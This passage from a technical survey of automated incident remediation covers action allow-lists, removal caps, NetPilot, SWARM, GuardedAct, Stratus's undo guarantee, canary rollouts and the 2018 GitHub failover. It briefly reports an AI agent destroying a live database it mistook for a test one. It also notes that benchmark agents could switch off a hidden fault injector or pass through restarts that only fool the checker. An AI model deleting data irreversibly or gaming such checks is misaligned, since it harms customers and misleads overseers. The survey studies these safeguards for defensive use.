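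They fed the system 54 alerts from three staged attacks and held every proposed action for approval. In one attack, the model correctly proposed killing a process but took the wrong identifier from the alert. The format check would have rejected that command. In another, an intruder was using a stolen account. The model proposed four times to block the intruder's network address but never to disable the account. The checks would have allowed the block because the action is on the list and the format was correct, and the stolen account would have stayed open.

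A list of permitted actions stops a model from inventing a destructive command, but the model can still pick the wrong item. Even a short list can include drastic actions, and this one includes deleting files. The checks take almost no time, but some faults need actions that aren't on the list. Koutidis and colleagues point out that installing a patch or reverting a configuration would require a longer list or a person's approval. Takayama met the same limit when Amazon's agent drew up a plan that it wasn't allowed to carry out.

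Permissions can enforce a limit outside the model, so that it holds whatever the model writes. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an operations agent into parts with different rights. One part plans but can't touch the system. Another runs commands that only read data, so a mistake during diagnosis can't restart anything. A third can change the system, but only with commands on an approved list, and it can request one more reading before it acts. On a benchmark of 86 cloud-operations tasks, the agent succeeded in at least one of five attempts on 66.3% of the tasks, compared with 41.9% for the best earlier system. The agent evidently could still perform well with its rights separated. However, the result doesn't show how many harmful commands the approved list stopped, and an operator can't rely on the best of five attempts during a live outage.

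### Caps on removal

Taking a broken server out of service quickly can be very important. Many load balancers send each new request to the server with the fewest requests in progress. Cui's *Amazon Builders' Library in Focus 6*, summarising an article by the AWS engineer David Yanacek, explains that a server that rejects everything instantly always looks idle, so it can attract more requests than the healthy ones.

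An engineer's blog post, *Health Guardian*, describes a program that removes failing servers without waiting for the engineer on call. It assesses each server by how many real customer requests succeed, because a server can pass an artificial test while failing its customers. The program has removed servers after as little as 10 seconds, where a person would take 5 to 30 minutes. The argument for its safety is that even a badly mistaken detector can remove only a few healthy servers, because the program sets a very low limit on the rate of removals and checks that enough capacity remains.

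Suppose a company has 1,000 servers running at 70% of capacity, so that it can lose just under 300 before the rest are overloaded. If a detector wrongly flagged every server for removal, a cap of five removals an hour would stretch the loss of that reserve over about 60 hours, even if nobody replaced any machines, and somebody would notice long before then. But if a power fault damages 50 servers at once, removing them all under the same cap takes ten hours, and each stays in service for about five hours on average. The cap works well for faults that affect one machine at a time. When 50 servers fail together, the program should remove the five it is allowed and call a person, because so many simultaneous failures suggest a common cause that removal may not fix.

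The cap has to cover every program that can remove servers. If a load balancer, a security tool and an agent can each remove five servers an hour, together they can remove fifteen. The capacity check also has to use the current load.

The choice of health check affects how often such a cap takes effect. AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* distinguishes three kinds. A liveness check tests whether the server responds, a local check tests the server's own parts, such as its disk, and a dependency check tests whether it can reach other services. If the shop's payment database goes down, every payment server fails its dependency check at the same moment. Automatically replacing them all would remove the remaining capacity without fixing the database. According to the online handbook *Health Checks and Readiness*, which quotes the Amazon article, teams at Amazon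 tend to let load balancers react quickly only to local checks. A central system handles failed dependency checks more cautiously and, unlike a single server, can compare servers with one another. This makes the reaction slower when one server really has lost its connection to the database.

### When everything looks sick

A *fail-open* rule ignores health checks when they mark every server in a group as unhealthy. In that case, AWS's load balancer sends requests to all of the servers, according to AWS's *Health checks for Application Load Balancer target groups*. The reasoning is that a fault in the checks or in something the servers share is more likely than all the servers failing at once, and that blocking every request would not help customers.

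In the shop, false alarms took two servers out of use, which overloaded the other eight. Those eight then failed their checks at the same time, with 200 requests waiting at each. Under a fail-open rule, all ten servers would have come back into use. Each would have received 85 requests a second and answered up to 100, so each queue would have shrunk by 15 requests a second and cleared within about 13 seconds, provided customers hadn't begun to retry.

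The rule is less helpful when servers fail one after another, because it takes effect only after the last one fails. Twilio's *How to use Health Checks to improve AWS Load Balancer Resiliency* warns that the last healthy server may end up with all the production traffic before then. Operators can avoid this by setting a threshold at which the load balancer fails open earlier, as AWS describes. If the servers marked unhealthy really are broken, customers sent to them then get error messages.

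Setting the threshold for action too high also does harm. Suppose the shop runs in three equal zones and takes one out of use only when 80% of its checks fail. A zone that fails half its requests then stays in use, and the shop loses a sixth of its requests while the fault lasts.

Failing open makes sense when the worst result is an error page. A server that might charge customers twice or overwrite their records should stay out of service even if every other server has failed.

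### Calculating the effect first

Fixed caps ignore where a component sits and how much traffic it carries. Network engineers have been trying to replace them with a calculation for more than a decade. *NetPilot* (Wu, Turner and colleagues, 2012) examined six months of critical failures in several large data centres. Restarting or switching off a component could mitigate 62% of them. The other 38% were configuration errors, which NetPilot leaves to people.

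NetPilot lists the components that might be at fault and the actions that might help. For each action, it predicts how many servers would stay connected, how many packets the network would lose, and how full the busiest link would be. It discards the unsafe actions and tries the rest in order. The predictions use recent measurements of the traffic between groups of servers and divide this traffic evenly among the paths that would remain after the action. The even split is an approximation that works because a data centre has far more connections than paths.

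The calculation has to cover more than the faulty component. In one small network, a switch sends 6 units of traffic up to four core switches, over connections that can carry 2 units each. Each connection consists of two cables. When one cable breaks, its connection can carry only 1 unit but still receives 1.5, so the network loses half a unit. Switching the whole connection off seems to solve the problem, because the other three can together carry all 6 units.

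But 12 units also flow down from the four core switches, to this switch and a neighbouring one. The core switch that has lost its connection must now send all 3 units of its share through the neighbour, over a connection that carries 2. The network loses 1 unit, twice as much as before. Switching off that core switch's other connection as well prevents any loss, because the remaining three core switches then handle 4 units each and send 2 to each lower switch.

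Operators who did this by hand considered only the components next to the one they switched off. Their predictions of the busiest link's load were often wrong by more than 20% of its capacity in the worst case, whereas NetPilot's were wrong by at most 5%. In one incident, the manual estimate wrongly showed that switching off a connection would be worse than doing nothing, and operators waited almost six hours. When Wu and colleagues replayed the data, NetPilot found a safe action about five and a half hours earlier. They report that NetPilot cut the median time to mitigation from 2 hours to 20 minutes, but their comparison of complete mitigations covers only three incidents, two replayed from records and one staged on a test network.

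NetPilot's weakness is that it measures the state of the network rather than what customers experience. *Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a link that corrupts about one packet in 100,000. If operators leave the link alone, 99% of connections run faster than 14.2 megabits per second. NetPilot always disables such a link, which pushes its traffic onto other links and lowers that speed to 3.6. If a cable then breaks elsewhere, NetPilot disables the congested link as well. The best response is to switch the slightly faulty link back on, an option NetPilot doesn't consider.

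Their system, SWARM, estimates the speed of individual connections under each possible action. It draws random samples of traffic and routes from past statistics and steps through them in slices of a fifth of a second. In each slice, a long connection runs at

$$\text{speed}=\min(\text{fair share of the busiest link},\ \text{speed that packet loss allows}).$$

Disabling a link that loses one packet in 100 usually helps, because the losses slow its connections so much. At one in 100,000, the lost packets hardly matter and the link's capacity is worth keeping. SWARM selected no action in more than 35% of the tests of its most common type of failure.

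For common failures, SWARM's choice was at most 9% worse than the best one available. In harder cases, where the switch next to the servers was also losing packets, it was up to 29% worse, while the best of the operators' written procedures was up to 57% worse. The 793-fold improvement that Namyar and colleagues advertise comes from comparing worst cases, in which short transfers took 79.3% longer than necessary under the next-best method and 0.1% longer under SWARM. Most of these tests ran on a small emulated network. In the later conference version, *Enhancing Network Failure Mitigation with Performance-Aware Ranking* (2025), Namyar, Ghavidel and colleagues report improvements of orders of magnitude on incidents from a large cloud provider.

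Errors in SWARM's inputs did relatively little harm. A wrong estimate of packet loss changes the ranking only when two actions are nearly equal, and then choosing the worse one makes little difference. SWARM depends on someone having found the fault and identified its type correctly. It also ignores temporary effects, such as the packets a switch drops while it reboots.

The calculation takes up to five minutes for a data centre with 16,000 servers. The cloud provider in the study wants a mitigation in place within five minutes of locating the fault, so at that size the calculation could use all five minutes. A protective relay has less than a second to act, so an engineer has to do any such calculation years in advance.

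### Separate limits on reach, reversibility and doubt

A network calculation can't tell an operator whether restarting a database will lose half-finished orders. Dai and colleagues, whose system can act, ask a person, wait or do nothing, try to cover such risks by learning from past incidents. They state the task as a *constrained Markov decision process*, a standard model for a series of decisions under a limit:

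$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]\le\epsilon.$$

The policy $\pi$ is the rule that chooses what to do in each situation. The reward $r_t$ is 1 if the action resolves the incident, 0 if it helps only partly or the system asks a person, and negative if the action fails or makes things worse. The indicator $c_t$ is 1 for a false remediation and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ gives later steps slightly less weight. The operator sets the budget $\epsilon$. Training applies a penalty to each false remediation and increases it while the policy is over budget.

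The budget limits an average, so each proposed action must also pass three separate tests:

- Blast radius is the predicted share of services that the action will disturb within 60 seconds. The prediction spreads outwards from the target along the map of which services call which.
- Irreversibility is 1 minus the predicted chance of undoing the action in time.
- Model disagreement measures how far apart five predictors are, each trained on a different sample of past incidents. If all five give the action a 70% chance of success, disagreement is zero. If three are certain of success and two of failure, it is about 0.68.

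The third test catches unfamiliar situations rather than risky bets, since five models can agree that an action is a gamble.

The tests distinguish restarting a database from clearing a cache even when both are equally likely to succeed. The restart has a blast radius of 0.70, or about 29 services in a system of 41, and a reversibility of 0.25. Clearing the cache has a blast radius of 0.10, or about four services, and a reversibility of 0.98. A single combined score could hide such differences. For example, an action with a blast radius of 0.10, an irreversibility of 0.95 and a disagreement of 0.10 has an average risk of only 0.38, although it is almost impossible to undo.

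In one of their test incidents, the payment service had lost part of its network connection. The usual runbook would have restarted a service that held unfinished transactions. That restart had an irreversibility of 0.59, above the limit of 0.55 for this situation, so the system rejected it and drained the service's connections instead. The incident was over in 52 seconds. If the model had estimated the chance of undoing the restart at 45% instead of 41%, the restart would have passed this check.

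Dai and colleagues tested the policy on a ticket-booking application with 11 kinds of injected fault and 12 possible actions.

| Method | Incidents resolved | False remediation | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | 0.761 | 0.183 | 0% |
| Language model without risk tests | 0.724 | 0.214 | 0% |
| Policy without the three tests | 0.731 | 0.201 | 3.8% |
| Policy with one combined risk score | 0.769 | 0.152 | 15.2% |
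| Full policy | 0.786 | 0.112 | 36.5% |

The full policy, which looks best, has a false remediation rate of 0.112, above the 0.10 budget it was trained to meet. Its resolution rate of 0.786 includes incidents that people fixed after the system escalated them. If engineers fixed 90% of those, the system resolved about 72% of the cases it kept, which is lower than the runbook's rate across all cases.

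The same question applies to the false remediation rate. If the rate counts all decisions, as the budget formula implies, the wrong actions came from the decisions the system kept, which were at most 63.5% of the total. That makes about 17.6 wrong actions per 100 kept decisions, only slightly better than the runbook's 18.3. Most of the improvement over the runbook would then come from handing over more than a third of the decisions.

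Still, the policy seems to hand over the right decisions. When Dai and colleagues made several learned policies hand over about 34% of decisions, the full policy had a false remediation rate of 0.114, compared with 0.138 to 0.148 for the others. The remaining mistakes may also be milder, because the tests reject the actions with the widest reach. The results can't confirm this, since a failed cache clearance counts the same as a failed database restart.

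The tests also helped when the diagnosis was wrong. One experiment substituted random causes in 30% of incidents, a realistic error rate for the diagnostic agents described earlier. The false remediation rate rose to 0.151, still below the runbook's rate with correct diagnoses.

Dai and colleagues show that false remediation in service should stay close to the budget, but only if the past data cover the situations and actions that will occur later, which they acknowledge nobody can verify in practice. Their own data were unusually favourable because a simulated operator had chosen a quarter of its actions at random, and each ran in an isolated copy of the system. The records therefore include the results of unsuitable remedies. A real company's records mostly cover what its engineers always do. If they have restarted the payment service at every failure for five years, the records contain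 no evidence about draining its connections instead.

The policy's average recovery time was 126 seconds, including the incidents it handed to engineers. Since it handed over 36.5% of decisions, the simulated engineers can't have taken more than about six minutes on average. With engineers who need half an hour, the average recovery time would be far longer.

### Trying the action in a replica

Another way to predict an action's effect is to try it on a copy of the system. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardedAct, which treats a language model's proposals like untrusted software. The model may propose only five kinds of action. GuardedAct applies each proposal to a simplified replica of the system and simulates the next 60 seconds. In the replica, small stand-in programs replay the last five minutes of telemetry.

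A service counts as degraded while its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before or its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. The damage $B$ is the share of the minute that each nearby service spends degraded, weighted by its traffic and summed across those services. For example, if a restart degrades the storefront (weight 1) for 40% of the minute and the shopping cart (weight 0.5) for 20%, then $B=0.4+0.1=0.5$.

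GuardedAct then calculates a *rollback confidence*,

$$RC=1-\frac{B}{B_{\max}}(1-r),$$

where $B_{\max}$ is the largest damage among the actions proposed for this incident and $r$ is a fixed reversibility score for each kind of action. The score is 0.90 for reverting a configuration, 0.45 for limiting incoming requests, 0.30 for shifting traffic, 0.20 for draining a server and 0.10 for a restart. An action runs unattended if $RC$ is at least 0.6, and otherwise a person reviews it.

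This formula has a serious flaw: it ignores the size of the damage when the model proposes only one action. That action's damage is also the largest, so $B/B_{\max}=1$ and $RC=r$. A restart proposed alone therefore always goes to a person, even if it would disturb almost nothing, and a configuration rollback proposed alone always runs, even if the replica shows that it would take down the whole shop.

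Adding a worse proposal can also make an action look safer. The restart with $B=0.5$ scores 0.10 on its own. If the model also proposes an action with $B=5$, the same restart scores $1-0.1\times0.9=0.91$ and runs unattended.

Dividing by a fixed quantity, such as the total traffic weight of all services, would make scores comparable across incidents. A configuration rollback would still always pass, because $RC$ can never be lower than $r$. To block a reversible action that does enormous damage while it lasts, the operator needs a separate limit on $B$, like the blast-radius test that Dai and colleagues use.

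Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a social-network application with five kinds of fault, each repeated 100 times. *Collateral damage* is the percentage of previously unaffected services that an action degrades.

| Method | Recovered | Collateral damage | Average recovery time | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acting directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
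| Language model with a closed list | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35% |

The closed list alone reduced collateral damage from 25.6% to 14.2%, more than half of the total improvement, without involving a person or slowing recovery. The replica and the gate account for the rest, but together they add 8.2 seconds per action and require a person's attention in 35% of cases. The tests used a language model roughly as capable as GPT-4, so current models would probably do less damage when acting directly.

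Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced the rate of harm from 12% to below 2%. It also increased the share of actions sent to people from 5% to 80%, and the recovery rate fell from 94% to 65%. Much of that drop may be due to time spent waiting for a person to respond, because a trial counted as recovered only if the system was healthy again within five minutes.

A replica can only reproduce what its builders put into it. GuardedAct's replica relies on a complete map of the services and simulates only one minute. It would probably miss two controllers affecting each other through room temperature, or a backlog building up over several hours, as one did at AWS in October 2025. A more faithful replica would catch more of these effects but would take longer to run and cost more to maintain.

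Even a perfect replica wouldn't catch a wrong diagnosis if GuardedAct used it only to check for side effects. Suppose the disk under the shop's payment database is failing, but the model identifies the recommendation service as the cause. Restarting recommendations disturbs almost nothing in the replica. If the model has also proposed a more drastic action, the restart easily passes the gate, and payments keep failing. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that an action aimed at the wrong service can look safe and run unattended. In the rule for acting or asking, the replica lowers $H$, the harm of a wrong action, but doesn't change $q$, the chance that the action is right.

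## Checking the result and undoing the action

A simulated copy of the system can reveal an action's side effects, but it usually can't show whether the action will fix the fault. The real system can show both, so operators often try an action on a small part of it, watch what happens, and extend the action or reverse it.

### Trying the action on a small part

Software companies release new versions in stages. Surfing Complexity's *The hidden trade-offs of fine-grained progressive rollouts* (2025) describes two common schedules. A company can update one region at a time, or it can send the new version 1% of the traffic, then 5%, then 10%. Engineers call the first small group to get the new version the *canary*.

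*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the automatic check that every change to code or settings at Meta must pass. After each stage of the rollout, the software waits for a set period, the *bake time*, and compares the changed machines with unchanged ones over the same minutes. A surge of users raises the load on both groups, so it doesn't count against the change, as it might if the software used a fixed threshold. If the changed machines do worse, most of Meta's release systems return them to the previous version, while some pause and call an engineer.

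A corrective action can go through the same steps. Suppose payments slow down after a release. Before rolling back the whole payment service, an agent rolls back one of its six copies and watches all six for two minutes. If that copy speeds up and the other five stay slow, the rollback works. If all six speed up, the problem was probably ending by itself. Without the five unchanged copies, the agent would have attributed the improvement to the rollback. This mistake is easy to make because alerts fire when measurements are at their worst, and many measurements then improve without any action.

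The trial also reduces the expected loss. Take the earlier figures: a 90% chance that the action is right, harm of 500 if it is wrong, and a loss of 2 per minute while the fault lasts. If a wrong rollback does harm in proportion to the number of copies, and the trial always exposes it, the expected loss is

$$0.1\times\frac{500}{6}+0.9\times2\times2\times\frac{5}{6}\approx 11.3,$$

compared with 50 for rolling back all six at once and 34 for asking a person. But if the fault costs 200 a minute, the second term alone grows to 300, and the agent should roll back everything immediately.

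Some actions, such as moving a database's writes to another data centre, can't be tried on a small scale first. The comparison can also fail when the two groups share a resource. If the rolled-back copy overloads the database that all six copies use, they all slow down and the comparison shows no difference. Meta partly covers this by also running the checks for the most important services connected to the changed one.

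### How long to watch

In *Gandalf*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) describe the system that monitors software updates to Microsoft's Azure cloud. They found that most catastrophic problems appeared within an hour of an update, so one part of the system examines the hour before and the hour after each update and decides in about five minutes. A second part examines 30 days of data and takes about three hours to decide. It is meant to catch slower faults, such as one that surfaced more than 32 hours after an update without any obvious spike.

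The length of the watch depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose a new payment version would charge $\lambda$ customers twice each hour if it ran everywhere, and the canary gets a share $f$ of the traffic. The chance of seeing at least one case in $t$ hours is

$$1-e^{-\lambda f t},$$

which reaches 95% when $t\approx 3/(\lambda f)$. For ten double charges an hour, a 1% canary has to run for 30 hours and a 10% canary for three. Either watch exposes three customers to the fault on average, so a smaller canary doesn't spare anyone from a rare harm. It helps with severe ones. If every payment fails and the software needs two minutes to react, a 1% canary loses only 1% of two minutes' payments. This is a good reason to start small and then grow.

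Other harms build up gradually. If a copy of the service has 8 gigabytes of spare memory and leaks 200 megabytes an hour, it will crash after 40 hours. An operator who watches it for the first two hours will see no crashes, but can detect the leak by measuring memory use, which will have risen by 400 megabytes.

Checking more often creates a different problem, since each check can raise a false alarm. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, 60 checks in an hour would reject a good change 45% of the time. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) presents a method used at Netflix that keeps the overall false-alarm rate below a set limit however often the software checks, so the software can stop a bad release as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

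Each false alarm halts or reverses a good change, and engineers learn to ignore a check that often raises false alarms. Meta cut the share of false alarms from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. Among other measures, it let teams test a proposed check on 30 days of past data before using it.

Azure receives more than 300 updates a day, so the longer monitoring continues after a change, the harder it becomes to tell which change caused a fault. Gandalf counts each fault as evidence against the updates that the machine received before it and in favour of those that came after. Over eight months, 92.4% of its alarms about updates to the machines that host customers were correct. But in one case, a faulty update silently deleted a folder. This caused no failure until a customer's later operating-system update needed the folder, and Gandalf attributed the failure to the later update. Reverting that update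 would not have restored the folder.

Even long monitoring misses a fault if nothing triggers it. Willison (2025) quotes Google's account of its June 2025 cloud outage. Google released new code region by region from 29 May, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, which nobody made during the release. When somebody made one on 12 June, customers' requests began to fail. Similarly, an operator who tests a restart at four in the morning learns little about how it would go at noon.

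### Stratus and the promise not to make things worse

Stratus, one of the agents that Clark and colleagues tested, follows a formal rule for keeping or undoing its changes. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, call the rule *transactional no-regression*. It relies on a score for the severity of a system's state $s$:

$$\mu(s)=w_1|A|+w_2|V|+w_3|L|.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ is the number of violated service-level agreements (promises to customers about things like response times), and $|L|$ is the number of unhealthy machines. The operator chooses the weights, and a total outage has infinite severity.

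Stratus makes a checkpoint, a record of the current state. It then executes a plan of up to $K$ commands and calculates the severity again. If the severity is no higher than at the checkpoint, Stratus commits (keeps the changes). Otherwise it aborts, and a separate undo program restores the checkpoint.

Suppose each alert has a weight of 1, each violation 2, and each unhealthy or unavailable machine 3. A system with four alerts, one violation and two unhealthy machines has a severity of $4+2+6=12$. Stratus moves all work off a faulty machine, and for a while there are five alerts, two violations and three unavailable machines, so the severity rises to $5+4+9=18$. Once the work has restarted elsewhere, four alerts, one violation and one unhealthy machine remain, and the severity falls to $4+2+3=9$. Stratus commits because the final severity is lower than the initial 12.

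In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, Stratus switches off every copy of a service, installs a defective version and starts three copies again. The severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. Stratus aborts, and the undo program returns the system to a severity of 15.

The guarantee assumes that only one program changes the system at a time, undo restores the checkpoint exactly, and no plan exceeds $K$ commands. Let $b$ be the severity when Stratus detects the failure. Reading data leaves the severity unchanged, a committed plan ends with severity no higher than when it began, and an aborted plan returns to its starting severity. Any step that starts at or below $b$ therefore ends at or below $b$, and by induction so does any sequence of steps.

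This makes exact undo the critical assumption. Stratus records its changes and the earlier state of each component in a stack, and reverses the latest change first. It rejects commands that it can't reverse and replaces some with safer versions, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. But the proof also requires undo to work after a total outage, when the software that would restore the settings may be down too. And restoring the settings returns the severity to its earlier level only if nothing else has changed. If traffic has doubled in the meantime, the old settings may produce a severity of 20.

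The proof needs $K$ only to ensure that each plan ends. Chen and colleagues set $K$ to 20 because agents' success rates levelled off after about 15 steps. They did not measure how much disruption customers would suffer during 20 commands.

Stratus was tested on two sets of simulated failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Agent | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
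|---|---|---|
| Stratus | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Stratus, retrying without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| Stratus, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Best other agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On the AIOpsLab benchmark, the Stratus agent solved nine problems when it could undo failed attempts, but only three when each new attempt started with the changes left by the last one. Its first attempt solved only two problems, while the best other agent solved six, so Stratus's lead came from trial and error. Stratus also took about 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with under four for that agent.

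### Harm outside the score

Customers experience the intermediate states, which the guarantee does not cover. Suppose the service with the defective version spends three minutes at a severity of 24 and three at 30. The extra harm is $3\times(24-15)+3\times(30-15)=72$ severity-minutes, although the recorded severity is 15 both before and after. Stratus may retry nine times, and it retried at least five times in more than 30% of the AIOpsLab problems. Five failures like this one would mean half an hour of worse service. Limiting the peak severity would reduce this harm. If undo began whenever the severity passed 20, the 12→18→9 plan could still finish, but the severity with the defective version would peak at 24 instead of 30.

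The score also leaves out lost data. If an agent freed a full disk by deleting last month's orders, the alert would clear, the severity would fall, and Stratus would commit. Its ban on destructive commands should prevent this, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may not cover every such command. The weights above can also hide harm, because clearing three alerts outweighs one new violation of a promise to customers.

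The assumption of a single writer holds only among Stratus's own programs. In a company, engineers, release systems and automatic scaling also change the system. Suppose Stratus records that the payment service has six copies, then changes the service's settings. Meanwhile, the scaling software adds four copies for the lunchtime rush. If Stratus aborts and restores its checkpoint, it removes those four copies during the rush. A safer undo program would first check that each setting still has the value Stratus gave it, and call a person if it doesn't.

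### False success

Before Stratus declares a failure resolved, it checks that the alert has cleared, that customers' requests succeed and that the components are healthy. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service was running the wrong program file. Every component looked healthy, so an agent that checked only the components would have stopped too early. But 115 of 117 test requests failed, so Stratus kept looking, corrected the file and tested again. This time all 120 requests succeeded.

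Undo added nothing on ITBench because restarting components is enough to pass 8 of the 18 problems. Chen and colleagues explain that ITBench's fault injector, the program that creates the failure, doesn't recognise a component after a restart, so the fault does not return. Eight of Stratus's nine successes relied on this, which casts doubt on them, because a wrong setting or a broken disk in a real data centre would still be there after the restart.

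Clark and colleagues designed SREGym to prevent such false successes. It hides the fault injector, which an agent could otherwise find and switch off, and it tests the live system instead of reading the alerts. For overloads that sustain themselves, the test continues for a while after the system appears to recover, in case it relapses.

Operators can make the same mistake with their own records. A restart relieves the memory leak described above for 40 hours, so a script would perform 18 restarts in a 30-day month. Each restart would clear the alert, and the log would show a 100% success rate even though nobody had repaired the fault. If a restart counted as successful only when the alert stayed away for a week, the rate would be zero.

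### A failover that GitHub could not reverse

On 21 October 2018, a 43-second network break led to more than a day of degraded service at GitHub, which stores and manages software projects. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) lists the events in order, with times in Coordinated Universal Time.

At 22:52, maintenance on optical equipment cut the connection between GitHub's main data centre on the US East Coast and its network hub there. GitHub kept its records in groups of databases, each with one *primary* that accepted new data and copied it to the others. A program called Orchestrator chose the primaries by a vote among its copies in several locations. The copies outside the main data centre could still reach one another and had a majority, so they began moving the primaries to the West Coast.

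The connection returned after 43 seconds, and GitHub's applications started writing to the West Coast databases. But the East Coast databases held a few seconds of writes that had never reached the West Coast, including 954 on one of the busiest database groups. Each coast now had data that the other lacked, so neither could simply copy from the other.

Monitoring raised alerts at 22:54, and by 23:02 engineers knew that many database groups were in an unexpected arrangement. By the time they were working out how to return the primaries to the East Coast, the West Coast databases had accepted more than 30 minutes of customers' data. The East Coast databases could not copy this new data because they held data that had not reached the West, and GitHub concluded that it could not switch back without putting customers' data at risk. Staying in the West made many applications in the East too slow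 to use, because each write had to cross the country. GitHub decided to keep the data and accept a longer outage.

GitHub's engineers paused some services to protect the data, then restored the East Coast databases from backups and let them catch up with those on the West Coast. GitHub tested its backup procedure every day but had never needed it to rebuild a whole database group. Transferring and loading several terabytes took hours. The primary databases were back in the East at 11:12 the next morning, but many of the databases that answered customers' queries were still hours behind. Traffic from the working day in Europe and America slowed them further, and they caught up by 16:24.

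GitHub then had to process more than five million queued notifications to other companies' software and 80,000 website builds. About 200,000 of the notifications had expired, and the system dropped them. Service returned to normal at 23:03, 24 hours and 11 minutes after the break. GitHub lost no customer data, though staff had to reconcile some writes by hand.

Orchestrator worked as GitHub had configured it. The failover was safe to reverse only until the West Coast accepted new data, which happened before the first alerts. Checking the result afterwards could not have helped much, so Orchestrator needed to wait before acting. A one-minute delay would have outlasted the break, but it would also have meant an extra minute without writes whenever the data centre really failed. GitHub planned to go further and stop Orchestrator from moving primaries to another region at all.

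### What nobody can take back

*Task-State Governance* (2026) separates actions that software can reverse from those it can only compensate for, for example by sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification. Some actions, such as permanently deleting an archive or completing a financial settlement, can be neither reversed nor compensated for.

Backups make some deletions recoverable, but they rarely restore all of the data. A company that backs up every four hours, as GitHub did, loses two hours of data on average if it can restore only from those backups. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups recovered only part of the data.

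If the shop's agent wrongly tells 1,000 customers that their payments failed, some will pay again before the correction arrives. Automated actions can also wear out physical equipment. Each time a large pump starts, its motor draws several times the normal current and its windings heat up, so a controller that switches the pump on and off ten times in an hour shortens the motor's life even if the pressure returns to its original level.

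*Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback, and even fewer offered a way to undo effects outside the agent, such as a payment.

One approach is to delay irreversible actions until the rest of the task has passed its checks. *Atomix* (2026) does this and, if the task fails, tries to compensate for effects that have already occurred. It depends on someone having correctly labelled which actions are irreversible. *Cordon* (2026) also delays outside effects until it has validated the whole task, and it offers true rollback only for data it controls.

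Holding an action back to check it first works for an email, because the agent can review the text before sending it. It doesn't work for most corrective actions, because the operator needs to check their effect on the system. For example, a valve has to be opened to find out whether opening it lowers the pressure.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a compensating action can also fail, and that an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint may repeat a payment it has already made. To avoid such repetition, the agent needs a record, stored outside the checkpoint, of the external actions it has already taken.

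Rollback becomes harder still when one correction changes several systems. Suppose an agent installs an older version of the payment service, changes the database to match and tells an outside payment company to use a different bank. If it later reverses only the first change, the newer version will run against a database that no longer fits it. In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) argue that all the systems involved must return to the same logical point, without erasing what other agents have done in the meantime.

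One proposal is for outside systems to label every change with the identifier of the task that made it, so that an agent can find and revert all of a task's changes. Changes would stay provisional until the agent confirms them, or come with a compensating action. Each operation would declare whether it is reversible and name its inverse. Systems would also offer private copies that use few resources for trying things out, and would accept a change only if the data it relies on is still current. That last condition would have protected the four extra copies of the payment service at lunchtime and stopped the delayed program in the AWS outage from replacing a new plan with an old one.

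This is mostly a proposal. Mraz and colleagues' experiments cover only coding tasks, where version control already makes most changes easy to revert. They note that incident response has no equivalent, because its effects are visible at once and often irreversible.

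## How plants and power grids justify unattended protection

For decades, automatic equipment has shut down refineries, disconnected power lines and cut power to towns without human approval. Its designers justify each action before the equipment goes into service by showing that the action leads to a known condition and calculating how often the equipment will fail.

### A state to stop in

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, describe a storage tank whose control system sets how fast it fills. If the control valve opens when it should not, the tank may overflow. To prevent this, engineers can install a second system, with its own level sensor, logic and shutdown valve, that stops the flow when the level passes a limit. This second system is a *safety instrumented system*, which Vatn (2022) defines in *TPK4120* as an independent layer of protection.

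Stopping the flow into a tank is the right response to a high level whatever caused it, so a safety system needs little diagnosis before it acts. The tank is then in a safe state and can stand for days while engineers look for the cause. Many shutdown valves have a spring that closes them when the power fails, so this common failure of the safety system also leads to the safe state.

The safety system has to be separate from normal control so that a single fault does not both create a danger and disable the protection against it. If both systems used the same level sensor and it stuck at a low reading, the control system would keep filling the tank and the safety system would not trip.

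Some safe states last only while equipment keeps running. A nuclear reactor's fuel produces heat long after the chain reaction stops, so pumps must keep supplying water. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) calculates a chance of about 4.3 in a million that a reactor's trip system fails to stop the reaction. In the generic reactor model the study started from, the signal that starts the emergency water supplies fails 642 times in a million. A more detailed model gave a much lower figure.

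### How often protection fails when needed

A safety system is idle most of the time, so a sensor can break months before anyone needs it. Engineers call a failure *dangerous* if it prevents the system from responding to a real hazard. Designers following the international standards IEC 61508 (electronic safety systems in general) and IEC 61511 (the process industries) calculate the average *probability of failure on demand*. Lundteigen and Rausand's *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* explains the simplified formulas for this probability in part 6 of IEC 61508.

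Suppose a level sensor has a dangerous failure once in 50 years on average ($\lambda=0.02$ a year), and a technician tests it once a year ($T=1$ year). Its chance of failing during the year is about $\lambda T=0.02$. If it does fail, it fails halfway through the year on average and stays broken until the next test. The average chance that it misses a dangerous level is therefore about $\lambda T/2=0.01$.

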